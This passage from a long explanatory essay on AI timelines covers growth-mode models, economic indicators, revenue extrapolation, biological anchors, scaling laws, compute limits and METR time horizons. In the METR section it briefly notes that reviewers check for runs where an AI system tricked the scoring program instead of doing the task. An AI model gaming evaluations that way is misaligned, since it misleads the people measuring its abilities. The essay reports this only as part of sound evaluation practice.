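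The economist Robin Hanson proposed a different shape for economic growth in 2000. As Roodman describes it, Hanson's model treats two million years of world output as a sum of exponential terms, which together reproduce the toolmaking, agricultural and industrial revolutions. All the terms are present from the beginning, but the faster-growing ones start so small that they have no visible effect for a very long time.

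Suppose an economy has a slow part of size 1,000 that grows by 0.1 percent a year and a fast part of size 1 that grows by 3 percent. After a century, the whole economy is growing by only 0.15 percent a year. The fast part overtakes the slow one after about 240 years. Most of the rise in the growth rate, from 0.3 to 2.7 percent, happens within about 160 years, and then growth is steady again. Hanson used the sizes and growth rates of such parts in the past to project the next one, and suggested that output in the next era would double in a matter of days.

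The AI forecaster Ege Erdil defends a looser version of this view, in which history consists of long phases with abrupt changes between them. He argues that Roodman's model is too low after 1820 and too high after 1990, just as a smooth curve would be if growth had jumped and then settled. Besides the growth figures, he cites the smaller families, city life and less authoritarian government that arrived along with industry. He compares such changes to a vapour condensing and then freezing as it cools.

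Defenders of the hyperbola (the curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date) responded with British data. Britain's economy grew by about 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781, already very fast for a farming society, then by about 2 percent a year until the early 1900s, and by more than 3 percent at times after that. Growth seems to have sped up gradually rather than in a sudden jump, and Erdil conceded that the picture was less clear than he had thought. Hanson's model can also fit the past more easily because it has about eight adjustable parameters, while Roodman's has four. A fairer test would fit both models to the data up to some year, score their forecasts for the following century, and repeat this for other years. Both sides were interested in such a test, but neither had settled the question with one.

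A hyperbola fitted to past growth implies a specific date. If growth eras instead change abruptly and at random, the historical record gives only a yearly probability that a new era will start. A probability of 1 percent a year means about a 10 percent chance within a decade, and 0.1 percent a year means about a 1 percent chance. Two or three past changes are too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Under the random model, steady growth up to today would also be no evidence against a sudden change next year.

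### Signs in the national accounts

Output might give little warning, but other economic figures could give more. In 2021, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", in which advances in computing and AI make growth faster and faster. He concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of the tests every month, alongside some indicators of its own.

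| Nordhaus's sign | Stanford's treatment, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily replace workers with machines | Left out, because timely estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | Neutral |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income | Strong evidence |
| The stock of capital grows faster than output | Left out, because it could move either way |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
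| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | Left out for lack of regular data |

The added indicators include real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand more interest before growth takes off. Real rates are high but not decisively outside their historical range. Of the tracker's 12 indicators, two give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation in these results.

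Even the two strong results are less impressive than they sound. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and counts anything at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations as strong evidence. A series that has merely kept rising as it did before 2010 can therefore score as strong. The lab says both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing their historical upward trends. Six of the 12 indicators reached at least the mild category, compared with the two or three expected by chance, but the indicators overlap and several were already rising before modern AI.

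AI can raise growth in two ways, which have different implications for the second phase. The first is construction. Suppose companies in a $30 trillion economy raise their yearly spending on data centres from $400 billion to $700 billion. The extra $300 billion is 1 percent of output, but if half of it goes to imports, it adds only half a point to growth. If spending stays at $700 billion the next year, construction adds nothing to growth. For construction alone to produce 15 percent growth, spending would have to rise by $4.5 trillion in a single year, even with no imports.

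AI can also raise growth through use. When a firm's staff produce more per hour with AI, productivity rises, and the gain remains after construction levels off. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures show somewhat more sign of building than of use. Computing equipment's share of all business equipment has returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s, and electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, but neither measure of productivity shows a break. No second phase followed the heavy investment in computing equipment of the early 2000s, so today's investment may not lead to one either. The lab's tracker doesn't divide AI's contribution between building and use. Whatever their combined contribution, American output growth was still around its historical average in July 2026.

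### Extending AI revenue

AI revenue has been growing far too fast to need thousands of years of data. At the end of 2025, the forecasters who devised the Automated Coder milestone made the simplest possible calculation. Revenue at the leading edge of the industry was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold a year. To reach $100 trillion, close to the whole of today's world output, it would have to grow 5,000-fold:

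ln(5,000) / ln(4.1) = 6.0 years

That puts the date at around the end of 2031. Doubling the starting figure would bring the date forward by only six months. The growth rate has a much larger effect, as the following table shows. In the rows where growth slows, the logarithm of the annual growth factor shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With a 10 percent slowdown, for example, revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 3.6-fold in the second and 3.1-fold in the third.

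| Growth from late 2025 | Revenue reaches $100 trillion |
|---|---|
| 4.1-fold every year | end of 2031 |
| 3-fold every year | 2033 |
| 2-fold every year | 2038 |
| 4.1-fold at first, slowing by 10 percent a year | 2034 |
| 4.1-fold at first, slowing by 15 percent a year | 2040 |
| 4.1-fold at first, slowing by 20 percent a year | never (levels off near $23 trillion) |

After two years, revenue would be about $290 billion with the 10 percent slowdown and $250 billion with the 20 percent slowdown. So a forecaster at the end of 2027 would have to distinguish between figures 15 percent apart to know whether revenue would reach $100 trillion in 2034 or never reach it.

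Most companies slow down much more than this. In data from the investment firm ICONIQ, the growth rates of fast-growing software companies usually fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. If AI revenue lost a third of its growth rate at each doubling, it would take about 70 years to reach $100 trillion.

AI revenue hasn't followed that pattern so far. OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 200 to 300 percent in 2025, and Anthropic's by about 800 percent. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached $30 billion, and by early May it was reportedly approaching $45 billion. Anthropic alone was therefore ahead of the 4.1-fold trend, which would have put revenue at about $36 billion by then. Projecting the same 4.1-fold growth from $45 billion brings the date forward only from the end of 2031 to autumn 2031.

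Anthropic seems to have expected much slower growth. A leaked internal projection put its revenue at about $150 billion in 2029, which implies growth of roughly 50 percent a year from its May 2026 level. At that pace, revenue would not reach $100 trillion until the second half of the 2040s.

Economic growth would speed up before AI revenue reached $100 trillion. Suppose every dollar of AI revenue is new output and the rest of the world economy grows by 3 percent a year. On the 4.1-fold trend, world growth would be about 3.7 percent in the year to autumn 2028, 6 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the year after that. Anyone waiting for a clear sign in world output would get about a year's notice. Treating all AI revenue as new output is generous, because a firm that spends a million dollars more on AI and a million less on staff may produce no more than before.

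Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, made a version of this forecast in 2025 that explicitly relates revenue to output. He started from about $10 billion of AI revenue in the United States, half of the world total, and noted that revenue had been roughly tripling each year. He guessed that AI adds ten dollars to output for every dollar its makers earn, so $600 billion of revenue would mean $6 trillion of output, or 20 percent of the American economy. If revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach that level in the first half of 2029. Most of the gain would come in the final year, when the economy would grow by around 10 percent.

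If AI adds only three to five dollars for each dollar of revenue, Greenblatt's date slips by about a year. He gave perhaps a 35 percent chance that revenue would pass $600 billion before 2030, with growth staying at least exponential until it did. He named chip factory capacity as a possible obstacle because he expected AI to run short of it in about 2029, just when the forecast requires the largest increase. He didn't particularly like the method, and thought it mainly showed that dramatic change within four years was plausible.

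In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. They tie revenue to capability instead of to time. The leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the index is now rising by about 15 points a year. They expect revenue growth to slow soon from this tenfold pace, so they assume growth of five- to sevenfold a year. They then guess the leading company's revenue when it first has an Automated Coder, and calculate when capability will reach the corresponding level.

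This method improves on a plain trend by accounting for how quickly companies build data centres. If they build more slowly, capability and revenue also rise more slowly in the model. But the AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on things the method leaves out, such as profit margins and how much computing power companies set aside for customers. The forecasters put more weight on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because it is less clear what level of revenue corresponds to an Automated Coder.

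Assuming that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, their overall median dates for the Automated Coder (not for the second phase itself) are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that the three methods give similar answers. But the same people guessed the inputs to all three, and they say they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, which weakens the evidence from this agreement.

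### Can a revenue chart prove anything?

Critics object that a trend is evidence about the future only if someone can explain what causes it and why that cause will last. Sales at the American sandwich chain Jersey Mike's rose from $2.68 billion in 2022 to $4.2 billion in 2025. If they kept growing at that rate, they would exceed the size of today's American economy in about 60 years. It is much more likely that growth will slow than that the chain will invent something extraordinary to sustain it. On this view, forecasters assume their conclusion when they extend AI revenue to a level that only human-level AI could explain, and then predict human-level AI.

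Defenders of extrapolating AI revenue argue that revenue grows because customers pay more for AI as it becomes able to do more of their work, and that far more work is left for it to do. Improving a sandwich, by contrast, doesn't give it new uses. Revenue, like economic output, is also harder to game than a benchmark, because millions of customers are unlikely to keep paying for something that doesn't help them.

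Revenue is harder to game than some other measures of AI progress, but it can still mislead. A reader of the AI Futures Project's update objected that much AI revenue in 2026 came from trial projects at large firms and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. Such revenue can grow without AI becoming more useful. Another reader pointed out that revenue can also understate progress, because competition between similar models could push prices down while capability keeps rising.

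Revenue also has a ceiling, since AI companies can't go on earning more than the world produces. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew 300-fold in about three years. At that pace, it would pass today's world output in 2030 and reach 24 times that in 2032. Critics argue that this absurd result discredits the whole method. The ceiling also makes the trend easier to test than most, because within a few years either revenue growth must fall sharply or world output must grow faster than it ever has.

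AI revenue would provide a useful test well before it reaches the ceiling. On the 4.1-fold trend, it passes $1 trillion a year in the autumn of 2028. One defender of the method would count revenue of $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year as fairly strong evidence of transformative AI, provided it was still growing strongly. That condition is essential because the leading companies of the internet and smartphone era also came to earn about $1 trillion a year combined, while economic growth stayed near its usual rate.

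## What do forecasts based on computing power imply?

A revenue trend doesn't show what it would take to build AI that could earn so much. Forecasters who start from computing power try to address this by estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and then when a developer could afford that much.

Suppose training an AI that could transform the economy takes 10^32 operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. According to Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a dollar bought about 4 × 10^17 operations in 2023, so the training run would have cost $250 trillion, more than twice the world's yearly output. If better chips and algorithms together cut that cost by a factor of 4.5 every year, it would fall below $1 trillion in just under four years. The forecast date then depends on whether anyone would spend that much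 on one model.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy made this method famous. Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Cotra used biology to make several guesses, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

The lowest anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 operations at 10^15 a second for 30 years (about a billion seconds). The highest is the computation of all the animal brains in evolutionary history, which Epoch AI puts at about 10^41 operations. The anchors in between are estimates for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain, and they depend on how far ahead the network must learn to plan. A network that handles one-second tasks gets feedback almost immediately, while one that runs year-long projects may need far more computation for each lesson. Cotra put 90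 percent of the weight on the anchors and left 10 percent for the possibility that they were all much too low, according to Epoch AI's guide to the forecast.

The highest anchor is 10^17 times the lowest, which developers have already passed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations. That is a hundred times as many as a brain performs in 30 years, but the second phase has not started.

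Cotra combined the anchors with projections of chip prices, spending and algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. These are dates by which somebody could afford to train it, so building and using it would take longer. Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of her inputs were uncertain.

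Two years later, she moved her forecast to earlier dates. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough to reach it, and had seen AI improve surprisingly fast.

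The strange anchors had little effect on the forecast, though they attracted most of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel each other out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-like network that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the forecast.

Cotra's forecast was off mainly because it underestimated how fast effective compute would grow. Drawing on a 2025 review by John Crox, Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra's inputs had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. About three-quarters of the shortfall came from algorithms, measured in logarithms because the sources of growth multiply. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, but they became about 200 percent more efficient.

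Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on six image-recognition models. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than the 2012 model to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test, but not at transformative AI. This adjustment was sensible but went in the wrong direction, though using the original figure would have closed only about a third of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that image recognition had become an easy problem with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced AI systems still had plenty.

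Training transformative AI would have taken roughly a trillion times (12 factors of ten) as much computing power as training the largest model of 2020. According to the waiting-time formula, reaching that level takes 22 years at Cotra's growth rate, or until about 2042, and 12 years at the actual rate, or until about 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after an initial surge. Davidson's extension of the model gave 2030 when Crox entered the corrected figures.

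Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major input, but the forecaster Marius Hobbhahn noticed that she had entered growth rates as single values, so her range of dates didn't account for the possibility that those rates were wrong. The model put the chance of a date as early as today's typical forecast below 10 percent. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, more basically, that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. No such approach had appeared by early 2026, and progress had mostly followed computing power, as Cotra expected.

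### Deriving the requirement from scaling laws

Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's framework in May 2023, wanted an estimate that didn't depend on biology. He used scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to past models, that relate training computation to how well a model predicts text.

Imagine a judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a human or a model wrote it. Each token gives the judge a little evidence. If *D* is the average evidence per token, an ideal judge who wants to be sure at odds of 100 to 1 must read about

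*N* = ln(100) / *D*

tokens. With *D* = 0.001, that is 4,600 tokens, about the length of a magazine article. A better model has a smaller *D*, so the judge needs a longer text. Barnett assumes that if nobody can distinguish a model's mathematics papers from a mathematician's, the model must be at least as competent as the mathematician. The forecaster then chooses the length of text over which AI has to pass, and the scaling law gives the computation.

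The computation required depends heavily on the length of text chosen. If *D* falls by 30 percent each time computation rises tenfold, passing over a text ten times longer, such as a short book, takes about three million times as much computation, because *D* must fall by a factor of ten. Human judges are worse than ideal ones, which lowers the requirement by an amount nobody has measured well.

Barnett concluded that fewer than about 10^35 operations would probably be enough to match a human over the length of a scientific paper, using 2022 algorithms. He treats this as a rough upper limit, because there may be methods that need less computing than imitating people. His central estimate was 10^32 operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three factors of ten. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* corrects for the upper limit by reducing the gap between the estimate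 and 10^25, measured in factors of ten, by two-sevenths, so that 10^32 becomes 10^30. Both corrections are judgment calls, and the second lowers the estimate by a factor of 100.

Barnett set a demanding threshold, counting AI as transformative only once world output or energy use exceeded 130 percent of its previous peak, or fewer than a billion people were left alive. He expected AI to meet this threshold within 15 years if nothing went badly wrong. After allowing for regulation, wars and mistakes in the model, he gave a 47 percent chance before 2043 and a median of 2045, although his most likely year was 2029.

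Barnett gave only about 1 percent to the first four years, mainly because there were too few chips. In 2023, all the world's AI chips could perform at most about 10^22 operations a second. Even with software as efficient as the brain, that was enough to run only about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human workforce of 3 billion. By the end of 2025, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By Barnett's arithmetic, that is enough for 80 million workers. This capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate it would match the human workforce in the autumn of 2029. Software that efficient may not exist by then, but a shortage of chips is a much weaker argument against an early date than it was.

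### From factors of ten to years

The table converts Barnett's uncertainty into dates. It starts from 10^27 operations at the end of 2025, which is 10^26 operations of actual computation multiplied by roughly ten for improvements in algorithms since 2023. The first column uses Cotra's growth rate. The second assumes that computation grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold each year. The third assumes that computation grows fivefold each year, as it has since 2020.

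| Operations needed (2023 algorithms) | 3.6-fold growth a year | 7.5-fold | 15-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 | mid-2029 | spring 2028 | autumn 2027 |
| 10^32 | end of 2034 | autumn 2031 | spring 2030 |
| 10^35 | mid-2040 | early 2035 | autumn 2032 |
| 10^38 | autumn 2045 | mid-2038 | spring 2035 |

The first and third rows show computing requirements one standard deviation either side of Barnett's central estimate. The millionfold difference between them shifts the forecast by five years at the fastest growth rate and eleven at the slowest. With 15-fold annual growth, even a requirement two standard deviations above his estimate would be met in 2035, ten years before his median date. His median therefore depends heavily on delays and slower growth.

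How fast algorithms improve is still uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from no improvement to 50-fold. Using METR's time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues estimate a 3.5-fold annual reduction, with a 95 percent range of about 2 to 37. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

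### Can computing power keep growing?

Growth of fivefold a year would allow training runs about 3,000 times larger by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chip production is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

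The leading companies can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their use starts at 20 percent and grows fourfold a year while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold, they will need every AI chip in the world by late 2029. They can also move chips from other work to training, which Epoch AI thought in 2025 could sustain fivefold growth in training runs for another year or two.

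After that, someone has to pay for much faster chip production. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. Computing power per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, so quadrupling computing power every year would require spending to rise 2.7-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically. Even the present scale of spending is becoming harder to fund. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter.

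Electricity sets a similar limit. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three times as much as a year earlier. If capacity kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029. All the world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts today. Data centres take about two years to build, so construction for 2029 would have to start by 2027. Epoch AI interprets OpenAI's forecast for 2027 as perhaps 12 gigawatts, which implies slightly slower growth than tripling every year.

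Two narrower bottlenecks are the stacks of very fast memory that leading AI chips need and the advanced packaging that joins this memory to the processor. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced processor production. AI companies could therefore get about eight times as many processors by outbidding makers of phones and other computers, but more memory and packaging would have to come almost entirely from new capacity. Packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024 and 1.9-fold during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent over those two years.

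These limits make the middle column of the table more plausible than the right-hand one from about the end of the decade. They matter little if the requirement is 10^29, because developers would reach it before the limits took effect.

### What would a slowdown do?

The middle column assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year even after growth in computing power slows, which may be too optimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for about a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over roughly a decade. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of this gain came from switching from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That switch saves more computation the larger the model is. Improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6. If developers stopped training larger models, some of the apparent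 progress in algorithms would therefore stop too.

Whitfill and colleagues build a different connection into their forecast of time horizons. Researchers need computing power for experiments, so fewer chips mean fewer discoveries. Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* the computation for training, *E* the computation for experiments and *A* the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

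d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

In the first equation, the time horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up progress, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If experiments grow steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, and algorithms then grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as experiments.

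Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, that is possible only if each 1 percent of extra effective compute raises the time horizon by a fixed percentage, *γ*. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of total computing power, then

growth of *Y* = *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of computing power

With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of 0.45 for *γ* and 0.95 for *λ*/*β*, the multiplier is about 0.9. Whatever its value, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving one halves the other. These are continuous growth rates, so a fall from fourfold to twofold growth a year is a halving. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen, and seven more doublings would take eight years instead of four. This is how OpenAI's spending projections lead to the delays of four and seven years for month-long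 tasks.

One test of whether *γ* is fixed used models of different sizes from two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of *γ* explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training. The largest models still did slightly worse than a fixed *γ* predicts. If that shortfall is real, each further gain needs more computation and slowdowns cause longer delays, with the delay for week-long tasks rising from two years to seven. Two families provide only weak evidence for either a fixed or a changing *γ*.

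The result would not hold if AI could speed up the discovery of better algorithms without more chips. The second equation has no term for researchers, so adding AI researchers would make no difference in the model. Whitfill and colleagues also tried including human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

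But the estimate they used for that check gives research labour twice the weight of experiments. If growth in computing power slows from fourfold to twofold a year while AI makes the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year instead of 1.6-fold, the same equations imply that the time horizon will eventually grow about 12 percent faster than before the slowdown. This assumes that extra researchers can make up for missing experiments, which may be false, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. The assumption can change the forecast by many years. In Davidson's model, which adds automated research to this method, full automation arrives around 2040 with the default settings and in 2053 if partly automated work can't speed up progress, according to Epoch AI.

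## What do trends in measured AI abilities imply?

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much computation a given ability takes. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI systems can do and extending the trend. Most benchmarks are poorly suited to this because AI systems quickly reach the top score. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, has no maximum because tasks can always be longer.

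### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The first version of the set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, ranging from small software chores to machine-learning research problems that should take an expert about eight hours.

METR then times people on the tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates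 or the times from its own quality checks.

Next, the AI system tries every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve to the system's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. A hypothetical system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.7 would succeed on 81 percent of 15-minute tasks and 19 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon would be only about 17 minutes.

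Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. If the line rises by *b* a year, the horizon doubles every ln 2 / *b* years. In the first paper, the doubling time was about seven months.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, though people often take it to mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so an engineer who already knew the code would often need less time. The 50 percent success rate is an average, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. On tasks close to its own horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

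### Has the doubling time really halved?

In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added harder tasks and reported a doubling time of about 110 days. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

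A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 a year, and a 3.6-month doubling time multiplies it by ten. Much of this difference comes from leaving out the slower early years, so it doesn't show that progress sped up threefold during 2026. In January, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was already shorter than 3.6 months. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written early in 2026, reported the tenfold pace. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The November trend shows no such slowdown yet.

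Comparing individual models' time horizons gives a less clear answer. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in February 2026 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Going from 12 hours to 27 by November would mean a doubling time of about eight months. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR measured the two figures on different tasks, and 12 hours was near the limit of what the earlier tasks could measure.

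### Extending the line

If a person works 2,000 hours a year, a one-year horizon is 74 times the present horizon of 27 hours. Reaching it would take 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and about 43 months if it doubles every seven. Ten doublings would bring the horizon to roughly 28,000 hours, or 14 working years. The table counts from November 2026 and also includes METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023, which is 4.3 months.

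| 50 percent horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | October 2028 | February 2029 | July 2030 |
| 14 working years (28,000 hours) | 10.0 | November 2029 | June 2030 | September 2032 |

Raising the requirement from one year to 14 adds only 14 months at the fastest pace and a little over two years at the slowest.

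None of these is a forecast of when the second phase will start, because nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would start it. METR counts only coherent pieces of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A one-year task is something like fixing a large system in which each repair reveals a new fault. Many jobs don't include tasks like that. Someone on a help desk mostly does ten-minute tasks, so a longer horizon on software problems would do little to automate that job, but greater reliability or access to the firm's records might do a lot. A laboratory might need AI with a horizon of many years to automate its research, or a one-month horizon might be enough if people split the work into smaller parts.

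A shorter horizon may be a useful warning. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume late dates once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. At the fastest pace in the table, the 50 percent horizon would reach two working weeks in May 2027.

Progress can also be faster than these trends predict. Researchers have measured a separate time horizon for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they expected this horizon to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model has already reached around 15 to 40 minutes, although this figure is rough because the model does so well on the tasks.

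### How much could the measurements be wrong?

METR can measure a model's time horizon only if the model fails often enough on longer tasks. The January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had human timings. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from under three hours to over twelve. Claude Opus 4.6 then solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, which left few tasks that could show its limits. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it could not put any upper bound on the model's abilities, though it judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

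Small choices in the analysis affect the results more when few tasks are still hard for the models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of older models less. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20 percent error in today's estimate shifts the forecast date for any longer horizon by about five weeks.

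The human timings could cause larger errors. METR averages only successful attempts, so if ten engineers try a task and only the best three finish it, the task looks easier than it is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The factor of 2.3 would move the date when AI reaches a one-year horizon by about four months at the fast pace, and a 10 percent change in the doubling time would move it by about two months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the longest tasks are longer than METR's timings indicate, and horizons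 have grown faster than METR estimates.

A more basic problem is that equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate, rather than assume, how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time humans take to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

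On METR's revised figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between those dates, so some of the speed-up since 2023 may not reflect faster improvement in ability. But the easy stretch can't explain all of the later growth. Horizons rose from one hour to 27 in less than two years, doubling about every four months, and were above the easy stretch the whole time.

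Longer tasks would improve the measurements, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same hourly rate, doing the same for 50 one-year tasks would cost more than 60 million dollars. Each attempt would also take a year, during which AI time horizons would grow tenfold at the current pace.

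### Work without a quick answer

A program can check the results of all of METR's main tasks. Companies can use the same kind of check to train models with reinforcement learning, which needs a clear and fast signal of success. Reinforcement learning helps much less when a good result takes months to recognise, as in choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

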